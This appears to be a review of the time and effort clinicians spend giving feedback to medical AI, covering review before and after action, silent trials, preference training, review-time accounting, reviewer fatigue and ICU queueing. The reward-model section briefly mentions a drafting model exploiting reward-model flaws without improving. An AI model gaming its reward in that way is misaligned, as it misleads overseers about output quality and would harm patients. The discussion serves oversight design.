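# Reducing the burden of expert feedback in the continuous oversight of AI systems

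## How expert judgments are used to train and oversee AI

Expert feedback is any judgment a qualified person makes about an AI system's output, such as a label on a scan, a rating of a chatbot's answer, a choice between two summaries, a corrected dose, or a signature of approval. Developers of medical AI depend on it because nobody can write a formula for a good discharge note or for a kind and accurate reply to a worried patient. Hospitals depend on it because the systems still make mistakes that take clinical training to notice. The people with that training already have full-time jobs, and every judgment takes time and effort. A system's feedback burden is the total time and effort experts spend on these judgments over the life of the system.

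Expert judgments are used to train AI models so that their later outputs improve, and to review the outputs of systems already in use. In live review, experts check outputs before or after they take effect, to prevent or reduce harm from bad ones. They often have to judge quickly, for example while a patient waits, and if they approve an output carelessly, it goes directly to that patient. Training judgments are less urgent, and one careless label among thousands usually does little damage.

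### One correction, two uses

Patients increasingly write to their clinics through online portals, and some hospitals now have a large language model (a system trained on text to generate text) draft the replies. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this task in which the model drafts a reply from the patient's message and a summary of the medical record. The clinician then deletes what is wrong or superfluous, adds what is missing and sends the result. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) covers 35 studies of such drafts. In the live pilots among them, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to change those they did use before sending them.

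*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) includes a real example in which a patient wrote about knee and elbow pain. The 103-word AI draft welcomed the knee's recovery, raised a possible x-ray or physical therapy referral for the elbow, and explained where test results would appear once available. The reply the physician sent was 59 words long.

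That edit was live review, since the patient received the physician's version, not the model's. If the software keeps both versions, the edit is also training data. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a single edit contains three kinds of training signal. The final text is an answer to imitate. The final text and the draft together form a comparison in which the final text is preferred. The amount of editing is a number that training can try to lower. Edits look attractive as a way to reduce the burden on experts because the physician did nothing extra to supply these signals.

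However, a correction that is right for the patient can be a poor training example for the model. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters in which software had drafted the clinical note. It estimated that clinicians added at least one piece of information that the model's inputs did not support to over 45% of the notes they edited. The clinician may have known this information from an unrecorded conversation, but a model trained to imitate such corrections learns to invent facts.

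### Before action, after action, or silently

Live review takes two forms, and a hospital can also run a system without letting it affect care. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) defines these three arrangements by what happens to the output and when a person looks at it.

In review before action, or "human-in-the-loop", an output has no effect until a person has accepted or changed it. Draft replies to patients are handled this way. The arrangement is easy to justify, but it takes a lot of experts' time because they must look at every output, so the burden grows in proportion to volume. It is also a weaker check than it appears. When a clinician sends a draft nearly unchanged, the draft may have been good or the clinician may have skimmed it, and the log looks the same either way. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee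 and colleagues (2025) had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, partly by editing AI drafts, and observed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence. Reviewers can also be wrong when they disagree with the AI. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted hospital quality measures from records, in which human error accounted for nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the human abstractors.

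Under review after action ("human-on-the-loop"), the system acts first and staff check later. An AI that telephones patients for routine follow-up has to work this way, because no clinician can sit in on every call. Staff read the transcripts of some calls afterwards, and the system hands certain cases to a person under a set rule, a step known as deferral. Safety depends on whether the rule picks out the right cases and whether staff find errors while they can still be reversed. A wrong appointment time can be corrected a day later, but wrong advice about chest pain may have caused lasting harm by then. Poursoltan and colleagues also describe an automated mode, in which people handle only the deferred cases and watch for safety problems, but they write that review before action may remain appropriate permanently for many applications.

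Silent running tests an AI system on real cases without endangering patients. The software processes cases as they arrive and logs its outputs, but nobody who treats the patients sees the outputs. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) describes a hospital AI that was first run this way, in "shadow mode". The method can expose failures that earlier testing missed. *The silent trial* (2022) reports on a model for predicting obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney from blocked urine flow, in infants. The model had scored 0.90 on a scale where 1.0 is perfect discrimination and 0.5 is chance, but it scored 0.50 in silent running on new patients. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and the image format had changed. After the developers corrected for these differences, the score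 returned to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases.

Silent running still requires a right answer to compare with each output, and some answers are much harder to get than others. When a model predicts an event, the hospital can wait to see whether the event happens. For drafted replies, it can compare each logged draft with the message the clinician sent anyway, as Seegmiller and colleagues did with 300 past messages, or pay experts to grade the drafts. Silent running cannot show how clinicians will behave once they see the output, or whether patients do better.

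### Preference comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

Training requires judgments in a form that an optimization procedure can use. Experts can write ideal answers, but these take a long time to write, and for qualities such as tone there is no single correct answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that people often find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one. So developers use preference comparisons, in which they show the expert two replies to the same message and ask which is better. Researchers have trained deep-learning systems on such comparisons since 2017.

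A comparison yields a winner and no score. To get from winners to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have had since 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden number, its reward r, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards. For replies A and B, with the gap d = r(A) − r(B):

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

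The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any gap between the two rewards into a probability between 0 and 1. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 1 / 1.37 ≈ 0.73, so experts should pick A in about 73 of 100 such comparisons. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

Because only the differences between rewards matter, adding 100 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. A preference comparison therefore cannot establish that a reply is safe to send, because one reply will be preferred even if both are dangerous.

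The model also treats the other 27 verdicts as noise around a scale that all experts share, but clinicians may not share one. Seegmiller and colleagues estimated that one clinician's reply, used as a draft, would save another clinician only 24% of the editing. Some of the clinicians they consulted thought that backup instructions ("if you feel dizzy, call us") burden patients more than they help. A single set of rewards fitted to everyone's verdicts averages over differences like these, so the result may not match any clinician's practice.

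### Reward models and direct preference optimization

A reward model is a language model modified to output a score instead of text. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small one that produces a single number. They give the model the patient's message with the preferred reply, then the same message with the rejected reply, and adjust it so that the expert's choice becomes more probable under the Bradley-Terry formula. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is 0.31 when the model already scores the preferred reply 1 higher and 1.31 when it scores it 1 lower, so most of the learning comes from pairs the model ranks wrongly. Once trained, the reward model saves expert time by scoring any number of replies that no expert has read. The drafting model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training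 by trial and reward) makes high-scoring replies more likely. As Liu and colleagues explain, the drafting model can drift toward replies that exploit flaws in the reward model without being better, so developers subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. Lambert (2026) sets out the algebra behind it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If the rewards were known, the best drafting model under the drift penalty could be found by multiplying the starting model's probability for each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term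 that is the same for every reply to that message. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels. The rest can be computed from two copies of the drafting model, one frozen and one in training. For each pair, DPO measures how far training has raised the probability of the preferred reply relative to the frozen copy, does the same for the rejected reply, and adjusts the model to widen the difference.

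DPO needs less computing power than reinforcement learning and is much simpler to set up. Lambert reads the controlled comparisons as showing that it performs slightly worse, perhaps because it learns from a fixed stock of replies that other models or earlier versions wrote. DPO can also have the odd side effect of lowering the probability of the preferred reply during training, as long as it lowers that of the rejected reply further. The choice between the methods matters less to the experts than it might seem, since both use the same comparisons. Lambert considers the data and the starting model far more important than the algorithm. A reward model does affect the burden on experts, however, because it remains available after training to score new outputs.

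Seegmiller and colleagues used DPO to train small models, of about eight billion parameters, to draft replies to patients. Unadapted models asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. Training the models to imitate 144,000 past replies left the figure at 2%, but DPO raised it to 29%. AI agents built the pairs for DPO, so no clinician had to compare thousands of them. The agents were guided by a list of themes that 13 physicians and nurses had helped to draw up. In most popular datasets of this kind, AI judges (language models that rate or compare outputs in place of a person) now supply the comparisons.

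### Why the need for feedback recurs

A set of expert judgments describes one model, at one date, on one stream of patients. All of these change after launch.

The model often changes first, and the hospital may not control when. Commercial vendors update their systems, which can change the response to an identical input. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026) therefore recommends that laboratories record the version they validated and reassess after any substantive update. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026) gave three chatbots the same 12 cases in April 2024 and again in March 2025. ChatGPT changed its answer in four cases, Copilot in five and Gemini in seven, and some of the changes led away from the guidelines. The models are old, and chance variation between runs probably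 explains part of the result, since the study lists two different versions only for Gemini. Still, a hospital that had checked the answers in 2024 could not have relied on that check a year later.

Old feedback can also become outdated because an update greatly improves the system. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 patient messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from the hospital's records software averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from two systems built on newer models averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the newer systems' drafts to take less effort to edit. Corrections to the weaker drafts would mostly concern faults that the better ones no longer have.

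Experts still need to check the answers of better models, at least on the evidence so far. Ekenci and Altan (2026), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, asked ChatGPT the same 61 questions in December 2024 and in August 2026. Fully accurate answers rose from 53 to 57, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the eight answers with clinically relevant errors in 2024, four were still misleading 20 months later, one of them because it gave radiotherapy a broader role than current guidelines do. The average quality rating rose from 3.75 to 4.82 out of 5 over the same period, and errors are presumably harder to spot in well-organized, well-sourced answers.

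Ekenci and Altan had to judge each round against the guidelines in force at the time, and those guidelines change. The American Thyroid Association issued new guidelines in 2025, too late for Effraimidis and colleagues to use, so the answers their experts marked as correct may already need review. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (2026) adds that new safety information and gradual shifts in local practice can also make a model less reliable. Patient populations change too, as the infants with suspected hydronephrosis did between that model's development and its silent trial.

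Training on feedback can introduce errors that nobody was looking for. Before any adaptation, the models that Seegmiller and colleagues tested offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. Training the models to imitate past replies reduced this to 23%, below the clinicians' rate. It also cut the share of drafts with backup instructions from 18% to 2%, while clinicians gave them in 22% of replies. A reviewer used to deleting unwanted assessments would now have to notice missing backup instructions, which is a different and probably harder skill. Similarly, when Jeong and colleagues trained models on unfiltered simulated clinician edits, the summaries became more like what clinicians write but contained more statements that the patient's records did not support.

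## How to measure the burden on experts

Before a hospital asks clinicians to check AI output, it needs to estimate how many hours this will take. The estimate depends heavily on how many minutes each review takes, which few studies have measured.

### An account a team can fill in

The core of the account is one multiplication:

Review time per day = outputs per day × share reviewed × minutes per review × experts per case

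A team then adds the time spent training reviewers, settling disagreements between experts (adjudication) and doing rework, such as correcting a reply that has already been sent.

Suppose a hospital's software drafts 400 replies to patients a day and one clinician reviews each draft. At 90 seconds per draft, the reviews take 400 × 1.5 = 600 minutes, or 10 expert hours. At 5 minutes per draft, they take 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, which is more than four full working days for a clinician. The table extends the 90-second case. Its first line comes from this example, and the other figures are guesses that a team should replace with its own counts.

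| Item | Assumption | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| Review before sending | 400 drafts, 90 seconds each | 10.0 |
| Second, closer review of a sample | 20 drafts, 5 minutes each | 1.7 |
| Adjudication | 5 disagreements, 10 minutes each | 0.8 |
| Training | 40 clinicians, 3 hours a year each, 250 working days | 0.5 |
| Rework | 8 replies that need a follow-up, 6 minutes each | 0.8 |
| Total | | 13.8 |

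The time per review should be a mean, although studies usually report medians. If nine reviews take 1 minute each and a tenth takes 10 minutes, the median is 1 minute, but the total is 19 minutes, nearly twice the 10 minutes estimated by multiplying the median by the number of reviews.

The share of outputs reviewed can also mislead, because a hospital may run two kinds of review at once. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians formally rated 356 of 7,545 AI-written notes (4.7%) for errors. Presumably they still had to read the other notes before signing them, so a measure of the burden needs to count formal rating and routine reading separately.

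Measures of the burden on experts should also include work done before launch. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch hospital where clinicians gave feedback on three to six rounds of instructions for the drafting model. Six physicians then tested the tool for three months in a dummy version of the records system, and every user had to complete an online course. The 16-week study that followed covered only 919 messages.

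### Measured times, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes

Breast screening is among the faster kinds of expert review. According to *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, specialists in the English program assess about two women's mammograms a minute. Two specialists examine every case, and a third reader or a group usually settles disagreements, so each case takes at least twice as much expert time as a single reading.

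At the slow end, *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 30 minutes per comparison. The project, at the Chinese company Xunfei Healthcare Technology, recruited ten licensed physicians with at least five years' practice each. For each case, two physicians independently checked two AI answers to a medical question against a rubric (a list of criteria) specific to that question, and a third, senior physician settled disagreements. The project paid them $4 per case, or $8 an hour. Geng and colleagues describe this as well above the market rate for text annotation, but hospitals in most rich countries could not hire physicians at that rate.

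Each half hour of a physician's time yielded about seven usable comparisons on individual criteria, or roughly one every four minutes. The 795 cases in the project's test set yielded 5,505 in total. One pass through the test set still takes about 400 hours, and two independent passes take 800. At the same pace, a single pass through 50,000 training cases would have taken 25,000 hours. For the training cases, the project used AI models to write and apply the rubrics, while medical professionals corrected batches of 500.

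Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues used the records system's audit log to measure how long clinicians took to reply to patients, from last viewing a message to sending the reply. Replies that kept a meaningful part of the AI draft took a median of 153 seconds, compared with 157 for replies written from scratch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Drafts reduced writing time from 88 to 74 seconds but increased the reading time beforehand from 34 to 53. In another 302 cases, clinicians opened a draft but discarded nearly all of its text, and those replies took a median of 171 seconds.

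A team should record how long the same work took before the AI was introduced, so that it can tell whether the AI saves time. With drafts, 400 replies at 153 seconds each take 17 hours. Without drafts they would take about 17 and a half, so the drafts save less than half an hour a day, if they save any time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports a similar result from the earlier trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues, in which access to drafts increased reading time, left reply time unchanged and made the replies longer.

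### The cost of checking AI-written notes

There is better evidence that AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, save time. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports a comparison of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. Adoption was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the records system overall. Some of the saved time may have gone to other work in the system, although the margins of error overlap. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a saving of 73 seconds per encounter, or 28%, in one emergency department.

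Studies seldom measure checking time separately, as *For the record*, a review covering dentistry and wider healthcare, notes. The review gives a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note in simulation. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* simulated primary care visits, in which scribes cut documentation from 36.3% of the encounter to 11.2%. But the encounter was not significantly shorter overall once it included reviewing and editing the note.

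*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* allows a rough comparison of the time clinicians spend reading AI drafts and the time they spend adding to them. Clinicians used the tool for 248 notes, and the study estimates that reading the drafts would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds per note. Clinicians also added 18,140 words, which would take another 5.8 hours at the study's assumed typing speed of 52 words a minute, so the additions probably took longer than the reading. The total is about 9 hours, compared with the 17.4 hours the study estimates for typing the final notes by hand. None of these figures include time to think about whether a draft is right.

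Thinking is probably a large part of the work of reviewing AI-drafted clinical notes, because few edits are cosmetic. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders examined notes from 200 encounters. The most common edits concerned orders (40%), symptoms (30%) and prescriptions (27%), and edits to language style were much less common (7%). In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians reported more effort where diagnoses required more complex reasoning and where billing and legal scrutiny were greater. A hospital should therefore time reviews separately by specialty.

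Documentation time can also fall because clinicians check less. Ruling this out requires measuring note quality as well as time. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, examined six prominent evaluations of AI scribes in real use. Five systematically measured efficiency, but none reported a structured comparison of how faithfully AI-generated and human-written notes preserved the patient's story.

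### Does quality fall as labeling goes on?

The account treats the hundredth judgment as equal to the first. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labeled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate, mostly in batches of 500. Their agreement, measured by a kappa statistic on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh. Kappa for the whole project was 76, which is excellent by the usual convention but doesn't show the decline.

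The students' average run of identical labels also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the three. This suggests that they were labeling with less thought. Neither the length of the tweets nor uncertainty about their language explained the drop in agreement. Speed didn't explain it either, because the students sped up most early on, while agreement was still high, and they spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed about than on the others.

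The best predictor of agreement was the delay between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three labels came within a minute and 65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy and read borderline cases similarly, and they recommend that everyone finish a batch within a window such as 48 hours. This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to separate from others. The later batches, which had the longest delays, also coincided with tests and the end of the semester, and students labeling at the same time may have talked to each other. High agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since three tired people can agree on a wrong label.

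Evidence on medical specialists is more reassuring, at least within a single session. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* followed 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women. Their cancer detection rate did not fall as they read 200 women's mammograms without a break, and their speed and overall accuracy improved. But *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports an analysis of 2.9 million mammogram readings in which readers missed slightly more cancers late in a batch, though they also raised slightly fewer false alarms. The researchers who did that analysis suggested batches of 60 to 70. In the MRI study, where each case involves more images, accuracy tended to worsen beyond 50 scans.

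Clinicians who check AI drafts have the radiologists' expertise, but like the students, they fit the reviews around other work for months. Their judgments will not necessarily deteriorate as the students' labels did, but a hospital should measure agreement in each batch so that it would notice if they did.

### What workload questionnaires add

Two hours of review can be easy or exhausting. Researchers usually measure how demanding the work is with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate things such as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) combined 21 studies, with 2,885 professionals in total, that used this or another validated measure of workload or burnout.

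Tools that draft clinical notes mostly reduced strain. In a randomized trial with 238 physicians, task load fell with both tools tested, but only one significantly reduced documentation time. Across three before-and-after studies, the odds of burnout roughly halved. However, most participants were volunteers and early adopters, and the likely effect on burnout in a new hospital ranged from a large reduction to a substantial increase.

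Imaging and alert tools gave mixed results. After one hospital introduced software that marks suspicious areas on prostate MRI scans, reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes and the radiologists' workload ratings did not improve. An AI that warned of sepsis in a children's emergency department raised the workload score from 43 to 57, but a tool for decisions about massive blood transfusion lowered it from 64.5 to 57.1 in simulation. Much of the pattern may be because a scribe takes over writing that the clinician would otherwise do, while an alert adds something to investigate, but the studies are too few and too different to confirm this.

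None of the 21 studies used a validated tool to measure the effort of checking AI output, so they cannot show whether note-drafting tools remove mental work or shift some of it from writing to checking. A team can partly fill this gap by asking clinicians to complete the questionnaire about the review task alone, right after a session, as well as about the whole working day.

### Interruptions, vigilance and responsibility

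Interruptions are hard to account for in time logs. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues excluded messages with more than 10 minutes between reading and starting a reply, or more than 6 minutes of writing, because such long times probably reflected multitasking. This is reasonable for comparing replies that start from a draft with replies written from scratch. But when the aim is to measure burden, it removes the cases in which a clinician was interrupted and had to work out where they had left off, along with some that were simply difficult. A team should report these cases separately.

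Review time does not capture how tiring it is to stay alert for errors that are usually absent. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, argue that AI scribes make this vigilance especially hard. The note does not exist until the consultation is over, so the clinician has to check it from memory, perhaps after seeing several similar patients. A missing symptom may be harder to notice than an invented one, because nothing on the page points to it. If the clinician overlooks an ambiguity, a colleague or administrator who was not in the room may later have to work out what the doctor and patient agreed. That time is part of the burden, but the reviewing clinician's log does not include it.

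Clinicians are fully responsible for a note written by an AI scribe once they sign it. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, Dutch cardiologists describe a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). It also added advice to continue chemotherapy to a cardiology note after the patient had talked about cancer treatment. Preston and colleagues point out that clinicians may have to answer for text they did not fully produce, while the promise of saved time puts pressure on them to check it quickly. Interviews can reveal this kind of strain better than timestamps.

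### Signs of overload

Teams can find most signs of overload in logs the software already keeps. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend the first three signs in the table. The others follow from the problems described above, and a team should treat them as reasons to investigate.

| Sign | What to log | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Longer runs of identical verdicts | Average run length per reviewer and batch | Cases have become more alike |
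| Falling agreement | Agreement on cases that two experts review, by batch | Harder cases or unclear instructions |
| Changed verdicts on old cases | Answers to a small fixed set, repeated with each batch | New guidelines |
| Reviews too short for reading | Time on screen compared with the length of the text | The reviewer read it elsewhere |
| Growing delay | Hours from output to review, and size of the backlog | A temporary rise in volume |
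| Work outside scheduled hours | Share of reviews before or after a shift | Personal preference |
| Rising strain | Workload ratings for the review task | Pressure from other duties |

The average run of identical verdicts should be compared with the average expected by chance. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest an alert when the average exceeds 1.8, but that threshold suits their mix of labels. If verdicts come in random order, the expected average run is 1 / (1 − S), where S is the sum of the squared shares of each verdict. For the tweets, this gives about 1.6. For a clinician who properly approves 90% of drafts and rejects the rest, S is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 and the expected run is about 5.6, so an alert set at 1.8 would go off constantly.

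Setting a minimum for review time is more useful than tracking the average, since speed did not predict disagreement among the students. The emergency department study's estimate implies a reading speed of about 240 words a minute, so its median draft of 168 words would take 42 seconds to read. A clinician who signs such a draft after 10 seconds has almost certainly not read all of it.

When several signs appear together, the remedy should be a rest break, a discussion of borderline cases or a smaller workload. Reminding clinicians that they are accountable is unlikely to help. Preston and colleagues cite research across industries suggesting that neither training nor accountability reliably prevents automation bias.

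## Why time-critical clinical work is the hardest case

Clinicians can take breaks or review fewer cases only if the reviews can wait. In an emergency department or intensive care unit (ICU), reviews often cannot wait, because advice to start a drug may be useless or dangerous half an hour later. Waiting for a review delays treatment, and the few people qualified to do it are already busy with patients. One judgment may require reading many hours of measurements. Even then, nobody may learn whether the judgment was right, because treatment changes what happens to the patient. These problems need different remedies, since a second reviewer can shorten a queue but cannot reveal how a patient would have done on another drug.

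### How a two-minute review becomes a half-hour delay

Suppose one clinician must approve an AI system's recommendations before they take effect, and each review takes 2 minutes on average. The clinician can handle 30 cases an hour, but queues will form even at 25 an hour, because cases sometimes arrive together and some take much longer than 2 minutes. The clinician cannot prevent this by working ahead during quiet spells.

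Queueing theory gives the average delay. It assumes here that cases arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If λ cases arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle μ, then:

Average time from arrival to decision = 1 / (μ − λ) hours

At 25 cases an hour, the average time for a case to wait and be reviewed is 1 / (30 − 25) = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. At 28 cases an hour, it is 1 / (30 − 28) = 0.5 hours, or 30 minutes. In both cases, the review itself takes only 2 minutes on average.

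| Cases per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to clear a case |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes |
| 25 | 83% | 12 minutes |
| 28 | 93% | 30 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes |

Some patients wait much longer than the average. Even at 25 cases an hour, about 8% of cases take more than half an hour to clear. Making review times more uniform shortens the average. If every review took exactly 2 minutes, the average time to clear a case would fall to 7 minutes at 25 cases an hour and 16 minutes at 28.

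The formula also assumes that the reviewer never leaves. A clinician who spends 10 minutes of every hour with a patient can review only 25 cases in the remaining 50 minutes. If 25 arrive each hour, the backlog will tend to grow throughout the shift.

At 28 cases an hour, adding a second reviewer would cut the delay from 30 minutes to less than 3, but each reviewer would then spend less than half their time on reviews. Quick review therefore requires experts with time to spare, and few hospitals have them. The alternative is to send the reviewer fewer cases. With 14 an hour, the average delay for one clinician would be under 4 minutes, but the hospital would need a safe rule for choosing which 14 to send.

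### Reviewers who are also treating patients

Clinicians who could give expert feedback rarely have an uninterrupted hour for it. In their narrative review of cardiac intensive care, *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit*, Vicent, Salguero-Bodes and colleagues (2026) write that staff must often act within minutes while interpreting a stream of pressures, oxygen levels, blood tests and drug doses. They warn that under such pressure, staff may give too much weight to an algorithm's apparently objective number.

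Checking the number can also require going back to the patient. Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability*, held focus groups with 38 ICU nurses in Istanbul. The nurses considered AI recommendations useful only when they could question, verify, delay or override them. One nurse described checking whether the monitor's reading was right and then reassessing the patient. Most of the nurses had rarely used AI for ICU problems, so they were largely describing how they expected to work. Still, a hospital that times only the clicks on a review screen would leave out the bedside visit, so its estimate of 2 minutes per case could be far too low.

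### One label can require reading days of data

Labeling past cases avoids the time pressure but can still take a lot of work. Wac, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Requirements for a Data Annotation Tool for Intensive Care*, watched seven ICU doctors, six of them junior, label five past admissions on paper. The doctors had to mark when staff were weaning each patient from a mechanical ventilator, which means reducing the machine's support with the aim of removing the breathing tube. Each printout was a table with a column for every hour and a row for every measurement.

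The doctors read through the table from admission to discharge and back, often several times, before marking anything, because no single row contains the answer. Some looked first for the removal of the tube and worked backward, while others looked for the first reduction in support. They then rechecked the data and adjusted their marks. Wac and colleagues concluded that labeling software should partly automate the work and let clinicians move easily between exploring the data, labeling it and correcting their labels.

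The workshop lasted about 45 minutes, or 9 minutes per admission if everyone finished. Seven doctors therefore spent more than five hours in total on five admissions. Labeling would probably take longer in practice, because two other clinicians had already chosen the relevant measurements from a record that can contain hundreds, and the researchers had fixed a definition of weaning, a term with several conflicting definitions. The study's purpose was to design software, and it was too small to estimate labeling speed in general. But it shows why the number of labels is a poor measure of the burden on experts, since one label in this task can involve reading records from several days of a patient's care.

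### When treatment hides the right answer

For many urgent decisions, nobody can look up the correct label later. Suppose an AI system warns about 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the 30 deteriorations. The records contain 10 deteriorations after 100 warnings, and the 20 most useful warnings look like false alarms. A model retrained on these records would learn that such patients are usually safe.

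Developers sometimes avoid this problem by using a standard definition to calculate the label from the record. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has one such definition, Sepsis-3, which software can use to mark when a past patient's sepsis began. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centers, based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model that perfectly predicted that onset an hour in advance would still prompt treatment six hours later than they wanted. However, all eight patients had sepsis, so the survey cannot show how often the same clinicians would give antibiotics to patients who did not need them.

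Treatment recommendations are even harder to check than predictions, because patient records contain only the outcomes of the treatments patients actually received. The AI Clinician, a well-known model for sepsis, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Sivaraman and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt it from the records of 18,143 patients. The model sorts patients into 750 states and, for each state, picks whichever of 25 dose combinations it estimates will best reduce deaths. To estimate how these choices would have turned out, researchers give more weight to patients whose doctors treated them much as the model would have. This can mislead if those patients differed from the others in ways the records do not capture.

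Asking experts does not produce a clear answer either. When senior physicians in the study treated the same cases without AI advice, they did not all choose the same treatment.

### How ICU clinicians used sepsis advice

Sivaraman and colleagues then tested how clinicians respond to advice that nobody can mark as right or wrong. They recruited 24 ICU clinicians, 15 of them attending physicians, and gave each one four real cases over a video call. For both fluids and vasopressors, the clinician chose whether to start or increase treatment, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged. Clinicians had no AI advice for the first case but received it for the other three, for a total of 72 decisions made with AI. The researchers chose cases in which the model's advice differed from the most common treatment in past records.

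Clinicians made the same choice as the AI about 42% of the time with its advice and 33% of the time without it, so most of the matches would probably have happened anyway. The 33% comes from only 24 decisions, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Clinicians rated the advice as more useful when it was explained, but they did not follow it noticeably more often.

The clinicians thought aloud as they worked, and the recordings show how they treated the advice. Seven ignored it throughout. The largest group, 12 clinicians, negotiated with it, taking some parts and leaving others. The advice had no influence on 18 of this group's 36 decisions, and the group adopted it fully in only 6. Three clinicians considered the whole recommendation and then accepted or rejected it, and two mostly trusted it.

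A log of accepted and rejected advice would misrepresent many of these decisions. One clinician did not object to starting a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if they did not work. The log would record this as a rejection. Another clinician followed the AI's advice because the choice seemed like "a coin toss anyway", which the log would record as an endorsement.

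Clinicians also rated cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale when they saw the AI's ranked alternatives than when they had no AI. The order of the cases may explain part of this difference, since the case without AI always came first. One clinician spent extra effort trying to guess where a recommendation had come from. Another found a suggested fluid dose helpful because it left one less decision once they agreed with the general plan. An AI may save effort on details but add effort where clinicians disagree with its main recommendation.

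### High override rates and alert fatigue

There is much more data on overrides of medication alerts, the warnings that prescribing software shows when, for example, two drugs may interact. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Many people take such figures as evidence of alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop paying attention to warnings because so many do not matter.

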